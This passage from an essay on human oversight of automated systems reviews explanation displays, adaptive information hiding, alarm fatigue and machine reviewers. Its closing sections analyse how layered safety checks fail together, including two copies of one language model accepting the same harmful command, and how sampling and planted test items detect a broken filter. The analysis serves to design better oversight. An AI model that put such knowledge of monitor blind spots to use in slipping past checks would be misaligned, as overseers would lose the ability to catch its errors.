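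The method also requires the designer to know the true rewards, but an overseer is often looking for cases where the system doesn't behave as its designer expected. A ship's display might shorten its reasons to "gave way to crossing traffic", which is accurate for nearly every turn. The display would show the same phrase if the system turned because it mistook an anchored barge for a ferry. Participants in the study had no time limit or other duties and didn't have to find a mistake, so the study doesn't show how often people would miss an error like this.

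### Letting the operator choose

An operator may know better than the designer when she needs the details. The Army study advised hiding most information from busy pilots unless they ask for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested giving people this choice in their two 2025 experiments with students and the vehicle task. They reasoned that people pay more attention to information they expect to be valuable, so someone who asks for the fuller display should study it more carefully than someone who gets it automatically.

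In the first experiment, participants chose the plainer or fuller display for each mission before seeing the program's advice. In the second, they started with the plainer display and could click for the fuller one at any time. The program was right 80 percent of the time. Participants chose the fuller display on 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second. Individuals differed a great deal. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never opened the fuller display and 12 opened it every time.

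People were no better at telling right advice from wrong when they had the choice than when they used either fixed display. In the first experiment, they also rated their workload higher after missions with the choice, perhaps because choosing is a small task in its own right. In the second experiment, people rated their workload after every mission, and the ratings did not differ significantly.

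The results are a little more favourable if the aim is to save reading. In the first experiment, participants accepted 88 percent of correct advice with the plainer display, 91 percent when they could choose to open the fuller one, and 92 percent when the fuller one was always shown. Having the choice gave them most of the benefit, though they opened the fuller display on fewer than half of the missions. But the benefit was in accepting correct advice, and participants were also more inclined to agree with the program than with the plainer display.

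The choice was less useful for oversight because people based it on how hard a mission looked. In the first experiment, they rated the difficulty of missions where they chose the fuller display at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. They chose it about equally often on high-risk and low-risk missions (40 and 37 percent), although a mistake on a high-risk mission reduced their bonus more. A program can also be wrong about missions that look easy. If ten recommendations in a block of 50 missions are wrong, someone who opens the display 41 percent of the time, regardless of where the errors are, will have it open for only about four of the ten.

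Tatasciore and colleagues propose showing people an estimate of each mission's difficulty, based on their own past performance. This might correct a person's overestimate of her ability, but it wouldn't show her the program's mistakes. The researchers couldn't tell whether participants did better on the missions where they opened the fuller display, because those missions were probably harder.

The fuller display in the experiments also had none of the drawbacks that are the main reason to hide one. It appeared immediately, did not clutter the screen and took no time away from another job. The researchers did not add clutter or a delay because people in a pilot test were already reluctant to choose the fuller display. A navigator with a crowded radar screen might benefit more from hiding the details until she wants them, but she would also have less time to notice that she needs them.

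### Letting the system choose

Software could make the choice for her if it could detect how busy she was or how much she trusted it. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* with a simulated search for gunmen. Participants searched 15 buildings in each mission, and half of all buildings were dangerous. Before each search, a robot that was right 70 percent of the time recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds.

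The simplest display showed the robot's report and recommendation. The middle one added a bar for the level of danger the robot had detected, and the fullest also included seven thermal images from inside the building. The researchers used data from 196 people to build a model in which a person's trust and workload could each be low or high. The software inferred trust from whether people agreed with the robot and workload from how quickly they answered, with the dividing line at about 1.2 seconds. It then picked a display according to how much the designer valued good decisions over quick ones. When good decisions mattered most, for example, it showed the thermal images to people who seemed very trusting, so that they would check the robot's report.

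In tests with another 197 people, the adaptive displays produced results between those of the plainest and fullest fixed displays. People who always had the thermal images made the best decisions but took the longest. One adaptive version led to better but slower decisions than the fixed medium display. Akash and colleagues therefore gave designers a way to balance accuracy and speed, but adaptation did not produce both the best and the fastest decisions.

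The thermal images could save only a little time in this task. Someone who always wore heavy armour would spend 7 seconds on each building, and someone who always knew where the gunmen were would average 5, so even a perfect explanation was worth reading for at most 2 seconds per building. Following the robot blindly would take an average of 8 seconds, because three in ten of its "safe" reports were wrong and each of those mistakes added a lot of time. Participants didn't know how often the robot was right, but it was sensible to doubt its "safe" reports.

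The software would have counted such people as distrustful. In the model, a person with low trust rejects more than 99 percent of recommendations and a person with high trust accepts about 98 percent, so "trust" means little more than agreement. Someone who studies the images, spots a gunman and rightly rejects a "safe" report looks the same as someone who ignores the robot. A slow answer may come from an overloaded person or from someone carefully reading all seven images. A system that responded to slow answers by showing less could take information away from the people who were reading it.

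### The 2026 model of information overload

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, offer a theory of when software should hold information back. They propose that explanations use up working memory and so weaken a person's sense of control over her decisions, which they call autonomy. If autonomy falls far enough, she stops using the system. In their model, autonomy (A) changes over a short time according to

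dA = μ(I) A dt + σ A dW

where I is the amount of information on a scale from 0 to 5, dW is a random fluctuation and σ sets the size of the fluctuations. The drift, μ(I), is the average rate at which autonomy grows or shrinks:

μ(I) = μ₀ − βI − γI²

This β has nothing to do with the one in the information bottleneck. Margondai and Mouloua set μ₀ to 0.10, β to 0.05 and γ to 0.01. The drift is zero at the threshold

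I* = [−β + √(β² + 4γμ₀)] / 2γ ≈ 1.53

Autonomy grows on average below this level of information and shrinks above it. For example, the drift is 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.09 = −0.14 at an information level of 3. One unit of time is about ten minutes, so after half an hour average autonomy has fallen to e^(−0.14 × 3), or about 66 percent of its starting value. A person with a typical working memory gives up when her autonomy falls to 50 percent, which takes an average of about 43 minutes at an information level of 3.

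From this, Margondai and Mouloua derive the rule that the software should provide information while autonomy is high and stop when it is low. In their simulations, this rule gave an average decision quality of 7.8, compared with 6.4 for constant maximum information and 4.1 for none. Even so, 47 percent of the simulated users gave up, compared with 96 percent under maximum information and 10 percent under none.

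The simulations can't show that too much information harms decisions, because the model assumes it. Decision quality follows the formula

Q(I) = Q_max · I · e^(−β_Q I²)

which rises at first and then falls whatever positive values its constants have. Margondai and Mouloua also report that simulations confirmed all five of the model's predictions. But they compared simulated people who obeyed the equations with the solutions of those same equations, which checks the calculations and not the theory. They acknowledge that the model needs testing on people and say that an experiment is under way.

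The published numbers are also inconsistent. With the stated β_Q of 0.04, decision quality peaks at an information level of about 3.5, but in the results table it peaks at 2. A designer deciding how much information to show would get very different answers from the formula and the table.

The earlier experiments they cite support the assumption less than they suggest. They say *To Trust or to Think*, the experiment with pictures of meals, found that performance rises and then falls as information increases. But that experiment mainly varied when people saw the advice, and it did not test a range of amounts of information. Their summary of its results on timing is more accurate, since making people think first did reduce over-reliance.

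Margondai and Mouloua also report that, in work by Wanner and colleagues, physicians' performance was 55 percent with explanations of how a model works in general and 81 to 87 percent with explanations of individual decisions. This compares two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that more of either kind does harm.

Some of the experiments that Bhaskara reviewed suggest that too much information may still be harmful. But measuring only the amount of information leaves out how well a display presents it. In the vehicle task, people took less time with a full display than with a medium one that contained less information.

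The rule could also be dangerous in an emergency. An operator dealing with a fault is likely to be overloaded, so the software might withhold an explanation when a mistake would do the most harm. Margondai and Mouloua's model also raises a fairness problem, because software that followed it would give less information to people with less working memory, who might need it for the same decisions.

### Alarms and false alarms

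An alarm goes further and doesn't interrupt the operator until something seems wrong. Bainbridge thought this was unavoidable for rare faults, because even a motivated person can't keep watching for something that almost never happens. But when faults are rare, most alarms will be false unless the detector is extremely accurate.

Suppose a hospital monitor detects 95 percent of emergencies and gives false alarms on 2 percent of normal readings. If one reading in 1,000 is an emergency, 100,000 readings will produce 95 real alarms and about 2,000 false ones. About 95 percent of the alarms are therefore false, even though the monitor classifies about 98 percent of readings correctly. The hospital could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more emergencies.

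These proportions are realistic, judging by the hospital studies that Conklin and colleagues cite. At the highest alarm rate in those studies, a nurse with two intensive-care patients would hear an alarm about every two minutes. When most of these mean nothing, she has good reason to finish what she is doing before responding. In 2011, the ECRI Institute, an American patient-safety organisation, ranked alarms as the top health technology hazard.

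Alerts that the crew can't act on can also cause fatigue, as false alarms do. On the submarine display that Conklin and colleagues describe, a warning about old printer software appears in the same list as a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. The crew can't fix some of the faults at sea, and other alerts are there from installation and never clear. A technician who sees the same useless entries on every watch may stop reading the list. Removing alerts that nobody on board can act on would be a simple first step, and it wouldn't require estimating her workload.

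Conklin and colleagues propose that the software also estimate the technician's workload from what the submarine is doing. More than 15 tracked contacts, for example, or three manoeuvres in an hour would count as high workload. The software would also estimate how exposed the submarine is to cyberattack. If the crew is evading a torpedo and the submarine has no outside connection, minor alerts can wait. During a routine radio session, the crew is less busy but an intruder could get in, so the technician would see more alerts.

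This is safer than a rule based on workload alone because it also accounts for the danger of withholding an alert. The decision is harder when workload and exposure are both high. The software would then assess the importance of each alert and check whether experts on shore could take it over. The scheme is still untested.

Even a well-chosen alarm may reach an operator who doesn't know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who is told only about exceptions has no such preparation, so if she has to act quickly, she must do it with very little information. Relying on alarms saves her the work of watching but gives her more to learn when one sounds. A short history of the last few minutes might help, though she would need time to read it.

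### Machine reviewers

A system can flag the cases it is unsure about, but it will miss the errors it is confident about. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no overall gain in accuracy from confidence labels. A separate program, such as the second agent that reviews permission requests in OpenAI's Codex, might catch mistakes that the first one doesn't detect.

A machine reviewer can also write a criticism and leave the decision to a person. In the closest test among the experiments on explanations, Palod and colleagues gave people arguments for and against an answer. These people accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but the groups were too small for much confidence in the difference. A criticism gives the operator more to read, but it can direct her to one claim she can check. If the reviewer criticized nearly everything, however,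 the operator would soon start to ignore it, as nurses do with frequent false alarms.

Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm system isn't working, and the same question applies to any such filter. An alarm is silent both when the plant is safe and when the alarm is broken. She recommended "alarms on alarms" if necessary, but a second alarm can break too. She also doubted that having people keep a log would solve the problem, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

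One reply is that the second check doesn't have to be perfect, provided that it usually works when the first one fails. The share of dangerous cases that get past both checks is

share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose that each check alone misses 10 percent of dangerous cases. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such cases.

| How the errors overlap | Missed by the first check | Missed by both |
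|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 100 | 10 |
| The second misses half of what the first missed | 100 | 50 |
| Both miss the same cases | 100 | 100 |

The second check stops nine-tenths of the cases that would otherwise get through if the errors are independent, but none if both checks miss the same cases, even though it looks just as good when tested alone. Two fuel alarms that read the same faulty gauge will fail together, and two copies of one language model may accept the same harmful command for the same reason.

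A designer can make shared errors less likely by giving the second check different information. Bainbridge endorsed a similar idea for control rooms, in which instruments wired directly to the plant show the main readings and computer screens show the finer detail. If the computer fails, the operator can still see the main readings.

The technician can also be a partly independent check, but only if she sees some of the cases that the machine reviewer didn't pass on to her. Conklin and colleagues would keep a record of every item the software handled alone and require her to review a sample regularly. They hope this would also stop her from approving everything by habit.

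Such a sample can take a long time to reveal a problem. Suppose a reviewer clears 10,000 items a day, ten of which are dangerous, and a person examines 100 of the cleared items at random. Even if she recognises every dangerous item she sees, she has only about a 10 percent chance of finding one on a given day. Her chance of having found at least one would take about a month to reach 95 percent, and by then about 300 dangerous items would have got through.

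An organisation can find a broken filter faster by sending it items known to be dangerous. If a working filter misses one such item in ten, it will miss three in a row only once in a thousand, so three misses in a row are a strong sign that something is wrong. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Test items avoid this problem if someone removes any that get past the filter before they reach the operator. They can reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test.
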